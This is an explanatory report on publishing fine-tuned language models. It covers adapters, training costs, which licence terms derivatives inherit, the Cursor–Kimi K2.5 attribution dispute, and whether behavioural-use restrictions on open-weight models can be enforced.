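# Releasing fine-tuned language models: licence terms, the targeting of individuals, and tests for bias and failure

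## What is published when a fine-tuned model is released

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies and research institutes train such models on very large collections of writing, and some let anyone download the result. Other people then train the downloaded model further on a narrower collection, such as court judgments, counselling transcripts or political speeches, and many publish the new model. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. It also noted that users increasingly publish models derived from other people's instead of only running existing ones.

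Publishing a fine-tuned model raises issues that publishing a paper usually does not. The original developer's licence terms may apply to the fine-tuned model and to every later model built from it. A model fine-tuned to analyse one kind of text can also help someone single out the people who wrote that text. Fine-tuning can also introduce faults that no test of the original model would have caught.

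### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. To process a sentence, a computer splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns the tokens into numbers, and runs these through the weights layer by layer to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the weights. The training program compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next in a passage, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and can also change it.

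A fine-tuning project starts from a general model, called the base model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, is a useful example because its download page describes how it was made. The "8B" stands for 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text, which took 1.46 million hours of processor time on H100s, the specialised chips (GPUs) that AI companies use. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download the weights, even if the licence restricts their use.

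Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller, specialised dataset. It starts from the finished weights instead of random numbers, so the model already handles grammar, has considerable general knowledge, and only needs to be adapted to the task. If a law firm wants to sort contract clauses, each training example might be a clause followed by its category, and the program adjusts the weights until the right category becomes the likely continuation. A base model may itself have been fine-tuned. Meta publishes Llama 3.1 both in its raw form and in an "instruction-tuned" form that answers requests, and others can fine-tune either one.

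### Adapters

Fine-tuning all the weights produces a second file as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now common way to avoid this, which is to keep the base weights fixed and train a small correction to them. The weights of one layer form a matrix *W*, a rectangular grid of numbers. The correction needs the same shape as *W*, but Hu and colleagues build it as the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The layer used to compute *Wx* from its input *x*, and now computes *Wx + BAx*.

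A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold only 65,536 if each is 8 numbers wide (their "rank"). *B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like its base until training changes it.

The method is based on a guess that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the model itself. Hu and colleagues' results supported this guess, as the method matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on the four model families they tried. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

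That small file is an adapter. Hu and colleagues use the word for an older technique, but current usage covers theirs as well. An adapter holds only corrections to a 350-gigabyte base model, so it does nothing without that model. This suits anyone who runs many specialised models, because one copy of the base can serve a hundred adapters. Anyone who has both files can also easily combine them by adding *BA* to *W* once and saving the sum. The result is a complete model that runs as fast as the base and no longer needs a separate copy of it. A researcher who publishes only an adapter therefore adds a fairly small step for the recipient.

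### Why a small group can afford it

Training a base model remains expensive. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) gives the market rent of an H100 in December 2025 as roughly $2 an hour. At that price, the processor time used to train Llama 3.1 8B comes to about $2.9 million. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimate that training Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, cost more than $1.5 million. They also trained a 2-billion-weight model from scratch on consumer graphics cards for under $6,900, so ordinary laboratories are starting to be able to afford to train the smallest models. But their model only approaches the performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of Alibaba's smaller models.

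Fine-tuning a model can cost less than $100. Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning as a service, lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens in *Models & Pricing* for training an adapter on Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model. At that rate, one pass over 150 million tokens would cost $66. Smaller jobs are cheaper. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* reports more than 40,000 adapters, and in one set of experiments, those for Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds each to train and cost about two cents each. These figures exclude the cost of the training data. The same project spent about $120 to have another model write some 200 million tokens of training text, and data that human experts must label usually costs far more.

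Fine-tuning does not require special hardware either. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) describes 216 fine-tuning runs by one unfunded researcher on their own graphics card, which had 11 gigabytes of memory. The runs and their evaluations took about 16 weeks. Larger models used to require larger cards. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), a university project on grading short answers, put the limit for one 48-gigabyte card at 8 billion weights, even with a compressed variant of LoRA. In *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, Yang and Wen (2026) have since fine-tuned models of more than 123 billion weights on one consumer card. Their system keeps most of the model off the card and loads one slice at a time.

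In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) predicted that fine-tuning would keep getting cheaper. They cited several lines of research, including more efficient training algorithms, machine-written training data, and quantization, which means storing each weight with less precision. They thought cheaper fine-tuning would help poorly funded laboratories and speakers of minority languages, whom no large developer is likely to serve separately. They also argued that it would help people with malicious aims, and that the number of models needing evaluation may grow beyond what anyone can evaluate.

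That last worry applies to well-meaning groups too, because the computation needed for testing does not fall as quickly as that needed for training, so a group that can train a model may not be able to test how it behaves. In the short-answer grading project, running the 17,820 test prompts took 40 to 50 hours for each model, and the researchers dropped further experiments for lack of computing time.

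### What a release contains

"Releasing a model" can mean handing over quite different things. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a full release. It distinguishes completeness, which is about which components the publisher hands over, from openness, which is about how freely the licence on each component lets others use it. People often use "open" for both. For a fine-tuned model, six components matter most.

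| Component | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Every number in the fine-tuned model | Run the model in private, alter it, fine-tune it again, pass on copies |
| Adapter | The corrections alone | The same, after obtaining the base model |
| Training data | The texts and labels for the fine-tuning | Repeat or audit the training; read the texts, and perhaps trace their writers |
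| Code | The programs that prepare data, train and test | Reproduce the work, or apply the same method to other data |
| Model card | A document on the model's origin, intended use, limits and test results | Judge whether the model suits a given purpose |
| Licence | The terms on which the publisher shares the rest | Learn which uses the publisher permits, and on what conditions |

Anyone who has the weights can run the model, even if they never read the model card and ignore the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and White and colleagues add that its publisher cannot monitor or moderate what people do with it. By contrast, customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the short-answer grading project also used, can train a specialised version of an OpenAI model but cannot download it, so OpenAI can still switch it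 off.

Training data is the component that recipients most often lack. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history and found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Luo and colleagues distinguish open-weight models from "open-recipe" models, whose developers also publish the data mixture, code and settings. A fine-tuned model can be partly open-recipe if its makers publish all their own training texts and code but use a base model whose trillions of training tokens outsiders cannot inspect. Other researchers could then repeat the fine-tuning, but they could not trace a fault inherited from the base model.

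In practice, one web page often holds several components. The page for Llama 3.1 8B has the weights, the model card, the licence and an acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses). Visitors must agree to share their contact details before they can download anything, which is a simple form of gated release. Licences range from permissive open-source ones such as Apache 2.0 to company licences with conditions, like Meta's.

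### Who is involved

White and colleagues divide the field into "model producers", who train an original model, and "model consumers", who use or alter it. This puts a university laboratory that fine-tunes and publishes a model in the same category as somebody typing questions into a chatbot, and it leaves out the people whose words a model analyses. Answering questions of responsibility requires a finer division, into five parties.

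The base model's developer trains the general model, writes its licence and may build in safeguards, though *Beyond the Binary* warns that later fine-tuning can bypass these. The researcher who fine-tunes the model chooses the task and the data, and decides what to publish. The hosting platform, usually Hugging Face, stores the files, displays the model card and can require visitors to sign up before getting access. The deployer, which could be a clinic, a school, an employer or a police force, uses the model on real cases and may never have had any contact with the researcher. The people whose texts the model analyses typically have no agreement with any of the others and may not know that the model exists.

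The chain is often longer than this. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing number of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage popular models for others to use. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) contains family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants in a tree spanning five generations. Only 18 derived directly from IBM's release; the rest came from models that other people had already changed.

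The numbers are much larger for the most popular base models, and sources disagree on them. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report of August 2026, gives 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Fortune (2026) printed Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 the same month. Part of the gap probably comes from different counting rules. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen. With any of these totals, it is hard to see how the developer of a base model could look at each derivative, let alone at what people do with it.

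### An invented example

The following invented example is used throughout. A university group takes an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The group fine-tunes it on 150 million tokens to flag signs of depression in social media posts. About 5% of the people screened are depressed. The model correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

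*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models, all small enough to run locally, with earlier fine-tuned systems at detecting emotions linked to depression. It then analysed 469,692 Reddit posts from 2024 and 2025. The nine models worked from written instructions alone, with no special training for the task, so fine-tuning is not the only way to build such a tool.

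Before publishing its model, the invented group needs to know what the base model's licence allows, both for itself and for anyone who downloads the fine-tuned model. It also needs to know who could be targeted, since a tool for screening thousands of strangers will also run on the posts of one job applicant or one former partner. Finally, it must decide what to test before anyone acts on a flag.

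## Which licence terms a fine-tuned model inherits

A base model's licence lets other people copy and change the weights on certain conditions, such as crediting the developer. A fine-tuned model inherits any condition that still binds the people who publish or use the modified version. Nearly every open-weight licence has at least one such condition, though it may not be fully enforceable in court.

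### Licence families

Permissive licences allow almost anything, including selling a modified model under new terms. The MIT License requires only that every copy, or substantial part of one, carry the original copyright notice and the permission text. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, a general guide, treats fine-tuned weights as derived from the original, so the notice has to go with them. The Apache License 2.0 requires publishers to include the licence, keep existing attribution notices and mark the files they changed. It also grants them a licence to any patents that the contributors hold in the work.

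Copyleft licences let people modify a work but require anyone who publishes the modified version to use the same licence. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which also requires publishers to release the source code. The GPL is a software licence and fits language models badly, because the "source" of a set of weights could be the weights themselves or the data and code that produced them. Creative Commons, whose licences are common for text and datasets, calls the same idea "share-alike". A fine-tuning project is more likely to encounter these terms in its data or code than in its base model.

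Non-commercial and research-only licences let people study and modify a model but not make money from it. A licence's name can be misleading about this restriction. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, calls the licence for its M2.7 model "MIT-style", but according to BestHub, a technology site, commercial users need MiniMax's written permission, including for fine-tuned versions.

Behavioural-use licences allow commercial use but forbid a list of particular uses. Most are called RAIL, for Responsible AI Licenses. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its BLOOM model under one in 2022. Anyone who publishes a modified version must impose the same restrictions on their own users, as with copyleft terms, but may change most of the other terms.

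Finally, some companies write "community" licences for their own models, combining parts of the other licence families. Meta's Llama licences are the main example. They allow commercial use but include a list of forbidden uses, rules about naming and a limit on the licensee's size. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta calls this a "bespoke commercial license" rather than open source.

### What a Llama licence requires

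Someone who fine-tunes a Llama 4 model and publishes the result has five main duties under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025):

1. Pass on the agreement. Recipients must get a copy, and Meta's FAQ accepts a link.
2. Display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website, user interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. Meta accepts a mention in the first few sentences of an about page. It does not accept one in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article.
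3. Begin the new model's name with "Llama".
4. Include a text file called "Notice" with a sentence that Meta prescribes, which names the licence and Meta's copyright.
5. Follow the acceptable use policy. The agreement incorporates this policy by reference, so it is part of the contract even though Meta publishes it on a different page. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks it, and that person must then delete the model.

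Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same duties, with different version names and links.

In return, publishers own their modifications, as between them and Meta. Companies need separate permission only if their products had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 4 came out, so a company that passes that limit later does not need to ask.

The incorporated policy can contain restrictions that do not appear in the licence itself. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds the company's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Scout and Maverick, the two Llama 4 models that Meta released, are both multimodal. A start-up in Paris therefore has no right to fine-tune either of them, though it may use a finished product that a start-up in Boston built on one.

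### Terms change from version to version

The developer's name is a poor guide to the terms, because most large developers have changed theirs.

| Model | Main terms for someone who publishes a fine-tuned version |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Community licence, with a ban on using outputs to improve other language models |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Community licence, without that ban but with the naming rule |
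| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma before version 4 | Google's own terms, with use restrictions that publishers must pass on |
| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 | MIT |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | MIT plus a rule on displaying the model's name in very large products |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot's own licence, with extra terms for large businesses |

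Google and Meta have moved to more permissive licences. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0. Older Gemma models remain under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, so someone who publishes a fine-tuned Gemma 3 must still include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own terms, tell recipients about those restrictions, supply a copy of Google's agreement and mark the files they modified. Meta took a similar step in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion weights that Meta distilled (trained to imitate a larger one) from its Muse model, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0. A team that fine-tunes Muse Glimmer does not have to put "Llama" in its model's name or pass on an acceptable use policy.

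Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops Kimi, has instead made its terms stricter. Its *Modified MIT License* for Kimi K2 added one clause to the MIT text, which requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display "Kimi K2" prominently in its interface. The K3 licence has a similar clause and adds another. Businesses that sell access to language models need a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the two licences, noted that Moonshot no longer calls its terms a modified MIT licence and describes K3 as "open weight" instead of "open source". The change would make little difference to a university group that fine-tuned K3 for its own research, because Moonshot exempts internal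 use from both clauses.

DeepSeek and Qwen licences are mostly permissive now, but they too depend on the exact version. Recording Law lists DeepSeek-V3 as an MIT model, which is right for the weights published since March 2025, but the original weights of December 2024 came with DeepSeek's own licence, which forbids a list of uses. Alibaba released most of its Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0 but the 3-billion-parameter model under a research-only licence. It has not released the weights of some other models, so nobody outside the company has weights to fine-tune. BestHub notes that Qwen 3.6-Plus, for example, is available only as an online service.

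### What counts as a derivative

Most licence duties apply to "derivatives" or "derivative works", which licences define differently or not at all. A complete set of fine-tuned weights is a derivative on any reasonable reading. It is less clear whether the term covers adapters, merged models, models trained on text generated by another model, and models that run only as online services.

An adapter published alone contains none of the base model's weights. The MIT condition applies to copies and "substantial portions" of the original, and an adapter is arguably neither. Apache 2.0 excludes works that "remain separable from" the original from its definition of derivative works, and that description fits an adapter fairly well. Google's definition for the older Gemma models includes all "works based on Gemma", which probably covers adapters. Meta does not define derivative works, but its naming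 rule covers any AI model that someone used Llama to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve", so the rule may apply to an adapter even if it is not a derivative. It is sensible to treat an adapter as a derivative regardless, because doing so requires only a text file and perhaps a less attractive name, and the first person to combine the adapter with its base creates a full derivative anyway.

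A merge combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them, and its publisher has to satisfy the terms of both. Usually this means following the stricter terms, so a merge of a permissive model and a non-commercial one is non-commercial. But some licences conflict. The GPL forbids publishers to add restrictions, and a non-commercial licence requires one, so nobody can publish a merge of a GPL model and a non-commercial one without permission from one of the owners.

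Old licence terms can complicate merging even when both models come from one company. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same structure, so merging them is technically easy. But Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) forbids using the model to "improve any other large language model", and the Llama 3 licence has a similar clause. Averaging weights may well count as improving a model, even though it is not training. The clause exempts derivatives of the model itself, but Meta does not explain whether Llama 3.1 is a derivative of Llama 3.

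A model trained only on another model's outputs contains nothing of the original, but the original's licence terms may still apply. If a developer has Llama 3.1 write a training dataset and trains an unrelated model on it, that model's name must begin with "Llama" under Meta's FAQ. The developer doesn't have to display "Built with Llama", because the new model may not contain any Llama material. For the older Gemma models, Google counts a model trained on Gemma's outputs as a derivative if the training was meant to make it "perform similarly to Gemma". A small chatbot trained on Gemma's answers clearly qualifies. A classifier that learned one task from labels written by Gemma is a doubtful case, since it imitates Gemma only at that task. The MIT and Apache licences have no rule about outputs.

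In the last case, a company modifies a model and serves it online without giving anyone the weights. The duties in MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GPL begin when somebody distributes copies, so this company has none. The Affero GPL, a variant of the GPL, was written to close this gap for software, and developers of language models have mostly closed it in their own licences. Google's older terms count a hosted service as distribution and waive only the Notice file. Meta's agreement applies to any product or service that contains Llama. Moonshot's display clause depends on commercial use, whether or not anyone distributes the model.

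### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A public dispute over a model of this last kind broke out in March 2026. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on another company's model. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer known as Fynn intercepted the editor's network traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, soon confirmed that the base model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

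K2.5 has a display clause like K2's. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted the clause and asked why Cursor had not followed it. Cursor had announced more than $1 billion in annualised revenue the previous November, so it was far above the threshold of $20 million a month.

Robinson pointed out that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. This affects how much credit Cursor deserves for the model, but not its obligations under the licence, because the display clause covers derivative works and has no exception for heavily modified ones. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tested several candidates and chose K2.5. Starting from Moonshot's weights, Cursor continued training the model on a large collection made up mostly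 of code, then used reinforcement learning to reward its better attempts at programming tasks.

Cursor's better defence came from Moonshot. In a statement of March 20, which Willison reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". A model's owner can give a business partner different terms from those it offers the public, so a private agreement may have replaced the display clause. The statement did not give the terms of that agreement, so outsiders could not tell from it whether Cursor had ever been in breach. VentureBeat wrote only that Cursor "may not" have met the attribution requirements at first.

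Once Moonshot was satisfied, the licensing question mattered much less. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, called it a mistake not to have named the base model. Cursor promised to do so next time, and its technical report identifies K2.5. Moonshot's K3 licence, published four months later, exempts from the display rule anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner". An arrangement like Cursor's could now fit within the public licence if Moonshot had certified the host.

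The political consequences lasted longer and had little to do with attribution. In April, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that two committees of the US House of Representatives had asked Cursor's maker to explain its use of Chinese models. The committees published their findings in November. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a CNBC report, says the company told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

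### Finding the terms layer by layer

Cursor had one base model and apparently a private agreement covering it. A university group usually has no private agreements and several ingredients, each with its own terms. It can work through them in order:

1. Base weights. Trace the model back to the original developer, noting every modified version in between. Read the licence file for that exact version, and any policy that it incorporates. A licence label that somebody else put on a copy is not reliable evidence.
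2. Training data. Find the licence of each dataset and where its texts came from. The people who compiled a dataset can license only the rights they hold, and the writers of the texts may have kept theirs.
3. Machine-written text. Find out which model wrote any of the training texts or labels, and which terms applied to that account at the time.
4. Code. Check the licences of the programs used for training and testing, especially if the group plans to publish them too.

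The group then combines the duties from every layer and keeps only the permissions that all the layers grant. If one layer forbids what another requires, the group has to replace a component or ask an owner for permission.

Suppose the base model in the invented example is Llama 3.1 8B. The social media posts come from a dataset with a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. A proprietary model generated some of the labels that mark posts as showing signs of depression, and its provider forbids customers from training competing models on its output. The training code is licensed under Apache 2.0.

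The base model's licence presents the fewest problems. Meta allows the group to fine-tune the model and publish the result, subject to the five duties above, with "3.1" in place of "4".

The dataset's licence is harder to apply, because lawyers disagree about whether a licence on texts still binds a model trained on them. The licence governs copying and adapting the posts, but weights do not normally contain posts in readable form. The group can avoid the question by releasing its model for non-commercial use only. Meta's terms do not prevent this, since the group owns its modifications and can decide how to share them. A share-alike clause in the dataset's licence would be a much bigger problem, because if the model counted as an adaptation of the posts, the group would have to publish it without further restrictions, while Meta's acceptable use policy requires some.

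The machine-written labels are the main obstacle. The provider could argue that a depression classifier competes with its own model, which customers can also ask to classify posts. The group could reply that a narrow research tool competes with nobody. Providers sometimes address this question in their terms. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 let customers train classifiers on its outputs only if they did not distribute the classifiers, and this group wants to distribute its own. The restriction is part of a contract between the group and the provider, so the group cannot cure a breach by adding something to the model card. Unless the provider agrees in writing, the group should discard those labels and have people redo them, or use an open-weight model whose licence allows this use. Llama 3.1 would be convenient because the group's model must have "Llama" at the start of its name anyway.

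The training program's Apache 2.0 licence applies to the program and modified versions of it, but not to anything produced by running it, including the model's weights.

Once it has replaced the labels, the group could publish the model as "Llama-PostScreen-8B" (an invented name). The page would display "Built with Llama", include the Llama 3.1 licence and the Notice file, state the group's own non-commercial terms for its modifications, and list the dataset and the source of the labels. The group could not truthfully label the weights "MIT", "Apache 2.0" or "open source", because it cannot grant rights that Meta has kept. It could use any of those labels for training scripts it wrote itself. The group could not safely assume that publishing only an adapter would change any of this.

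Inherited terms can restrict what a fine-tuned model is used for as well as how it is packaged. Meta's Llama 4 policy forbids users from inferring private information about individuals, including their health, unless they have obtained the legal right to do so, and the Llama 3.1 policy has a similar clause. Flagging signs of depression in a named person's posts involves inferring information about that person's health.

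## What use restrictions forbid and whether they can be enforced

Licences mostly forbid similar uses, such as harassment and surveillance, but their exceptions differ. The exceptions often determine what a user may do with a model that infers something about people from their writing.

### Clauses that protect individuals

In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. The licences included BigScience's RAIL licence and Meta's licence for Llama 2. The table shows the types that matter most to individuals, together with the privacy clause of the Llama 2 policy.

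| Subject | What the clause forbids | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (Llama 2) | Inferring health, demographic or other sensitive information about individuals | The user has the rights and consents that the law requires |
| Inference (RAIL type) | Using personal information to infer more of it, including a person's vulnerabilities | The person gave informed consent |
| Harassment | Defaming, harassing, threatening or bullying people | None |
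| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will commit a crime, and other uses in policing, immigration or asylum | None |
| Surveillance | Military surveillance and research on it; live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | None |
| Health | Medical advice or clinical decisions from an unaccredited system | Internal research with independent oversight, or supervision by a medical professional |

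The two inference clauses look alike but can have opposite results. If an employer runs the invented depression model on job applicants' public posts, Meta's clause forbids it only where the law already does, so the clause adds very little in a country with weak privacy law. The RAIL-type clause forbids it unless the applicants agreed.

The stricter clause also covers research that most people would accept. To estimate how common depression is in a region, the invented group must first classify individual posts. Read literally, the clause counts this as inferring health information about every author, and people who posted years ago have not consented to it. If the base model came with this clause, the group might breach it just by testing its own model. The group could argue that posts without names are not personal information, but that depends on how easily someone could trace the authors.

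The surveillance clauses cover military surveillance and identifying faces for the police, so they do not apply to a school that scans its pupils' posts or a person who monitors a former partner. The harassment clause might cover the former partner's case, but probably only once the user acts on the results. BigScience's licence forbids predicting that an individual will commit fraud or another crime. Flagging someone as depressed is not such a prediction, though a police force that fed the flags into a threat score would come close to making one.

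Developers can write broader or more specific clauses. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) drafted several based on the documented weaknesses of real models. One model, trained on Wikipedia, classified sentences as positive or negative. Its documentation warned of racial and gender bias and of poor results on sarcasm. Their sample clause therefore forbids using the model to identify race or gender, and requires human involvement when it processes informal speech or unfiltered social media.

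Contractor and colleagues also give an example of a clause too vague to be useful. The licence for JSON, a common data format, requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". They point out that most users can convince themselves they comply.

### Which restrictions people choose

Developers who want their own restrictions can use a free online licence generator, which has ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, analysed the 308 licences that people made with it between March 2024 and May 2025, after removing obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code. The most common kind allowed research use only.

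The most popular clauses concerned deception, breaking the law and malware. The least popular concerned activities that risk death or injury, which the researchers suggest may be because people find it hard to imagine a text model causing either. These rankings are weak evidence of what developers want, because the compulsory clauses appear in every licence and only half of the users customised the selection. Some users may also never release anything under the licence they generate.

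Of the 1.7 million Hugging Face models examined in the same study, almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL licences accounted for 12.1% and conventional open-source licences for 61.5%. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found RAIL licences on 41,700 models, or 24% of the roughly 174,000 that were licensed. If the 12.1% is also a share of licensed models, as it almost certainly is, the number of models with RAIL licences rose to about 79,000 while their share halved. The researchers describe this as growing adoption, which is true of the count, but open-source licences grew faster. Google and DeepSeek have since moved some of their main models to licences with no use restrictions.

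### The argument that restrictions prevent misuse

Developers and policymakers often treat a use restriction as a safeguard. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open-weight models, Meta cited the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibits. For a restriction to prevent misuse through legal force, four things have to be true:

1. The developer owns something that it can license.
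2. The person who misuses the model is bound by the terms.
3. The developer, or somebody who will tell the developer, can see the breach.
4. A remedy follows that stops the misuse or deters the next person.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) examines these premises most thoroughly. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. They think many restrictions on open-weight models are probably unenforceable under US law.

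### Ownership of the weights

Copyright would be a strong basis for a restriction because it binds everyone, including people who never agreed to the licence. Anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. US courts have enforced open-source software licences on this basis.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. US copyright protects human authorship, and the Copyright Office requires a person to have had creative control over the work. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. The Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training too. They add that copyright does not cover methods of operation, and that weights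 are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

A decent objection to this is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though nobody can read it and a program called a compiler produces it automatically. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas weights have no human-written original.

Developers might instead claim copyright in the training dataset as a creative compilation, but taking everything on the internet is hardly a creative selection, and the United States has no separate right in databases. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily replace it.

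GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. In November 2025 a Munich regional court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in the weights was a form of copying. In that court's view, then, weights can contain a protected work, but the ruling does not give developers any rights in their own weights, because the rights at stake belonged to the songwriters. In theory, a developer could train a model to memorise a text that the developer wrote and then claim copyright in that part of the weights. Henderson and Lemley consider this unlikely, because the developer would be conceding the point that authors make when they sue AI companies.

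Even if copyright clearly covers model weights, the owner might not be able to sue for infringement when someone breaks a clause in the table. US law distinguishes conditions of a copyright licence, which the owner can enforce by suing for infringement, from other promises, which are enforceable only as contract terms. Courts have looked for a connection between the broken term and the rights that copyright grants, such as the right to copy, and a ban on inferring someone's health has no obvious connection to copying.

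The hypothetical group would have the same difficulty with its own terms. Meta agrees that the group owns its modifications, but that agreement cannot create a copyright the law does not recognise, so the group's non-commercial condition may be enforceable only under contract law.

### Who has agreed to the terms

A contract can bind a user without copyright, but only if the user agreed to it. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must accept before continuing, but are much less willing to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the terms, so Meta probably has a contract with that person.

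Use restrictions become harder to enforce when someone else downloads the fine-tuned model. Suppose a recruitment company downloads the depression model from the group's page, where Meta's licence is one of several files and visitors don't have to accept it. The company has had no dealings with Meta, and Henderson and Lemley stress that contracts bind only the people who made them. They also stress that copies of models often circulate with altered or missing terms. The group could improve its own position with a gated release, which requires every visitor to accept the terms, but it cannot do this for copies that other people upload.

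A valid contract may still fail in the United States because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law. If a contract claim amounts to copyright under another name, federal copyright law may displace it, even when the material has no copyright protection. The courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Midwest held that a simple contract is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only the parties. Many courts follow this.
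- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by a lyrics website whose terms forbade copying. The site did not own the lyrics, and the court found that its contract claim duplicated copyright.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California trial judge rejected the social network's attempt to stop a company collecting public posts. The judge thought that X was trying to build a private copyright system, but added that privacy laws are a different matter.

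Under the stricter decisions, the clauses closest to copying are most at risk. Henderson and Lemley rank bans on training competing models as the most vulnerable, and they count naming rules among the terms that relate directly to copying and derivative products. Clauses about harmful use are more likely to be upheld because they concern a purpose and protect an interest, such as privacy, that copyright does not cover. The rule that a fine-tuned model's name must start with "Llama" could therefore be legally weaker than the ban on inferring people's health, although publishers can see and follow the naming rule far more easily.

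Meta would have a reasonable case against someone who clicked to accept the licence and then used Llama to profile named individuals, but a poor one against someone who did the same with a copy obtained elsewhere.

### Seeing a breach

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what customers do and close their accounts. In January 2024, OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had built a chatbot imitating a US presidential candidate. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot monitor users in this way.

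McDuff and colleagues, who favour use restrictions, say that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". Existing software can detect that a project contains licensed code, but not what the project does with it. They discuss fingerprints, which identify the model behind a service, and watermarks, which are hidden patterns in its output. They also suggest public channels for reporting breaches.

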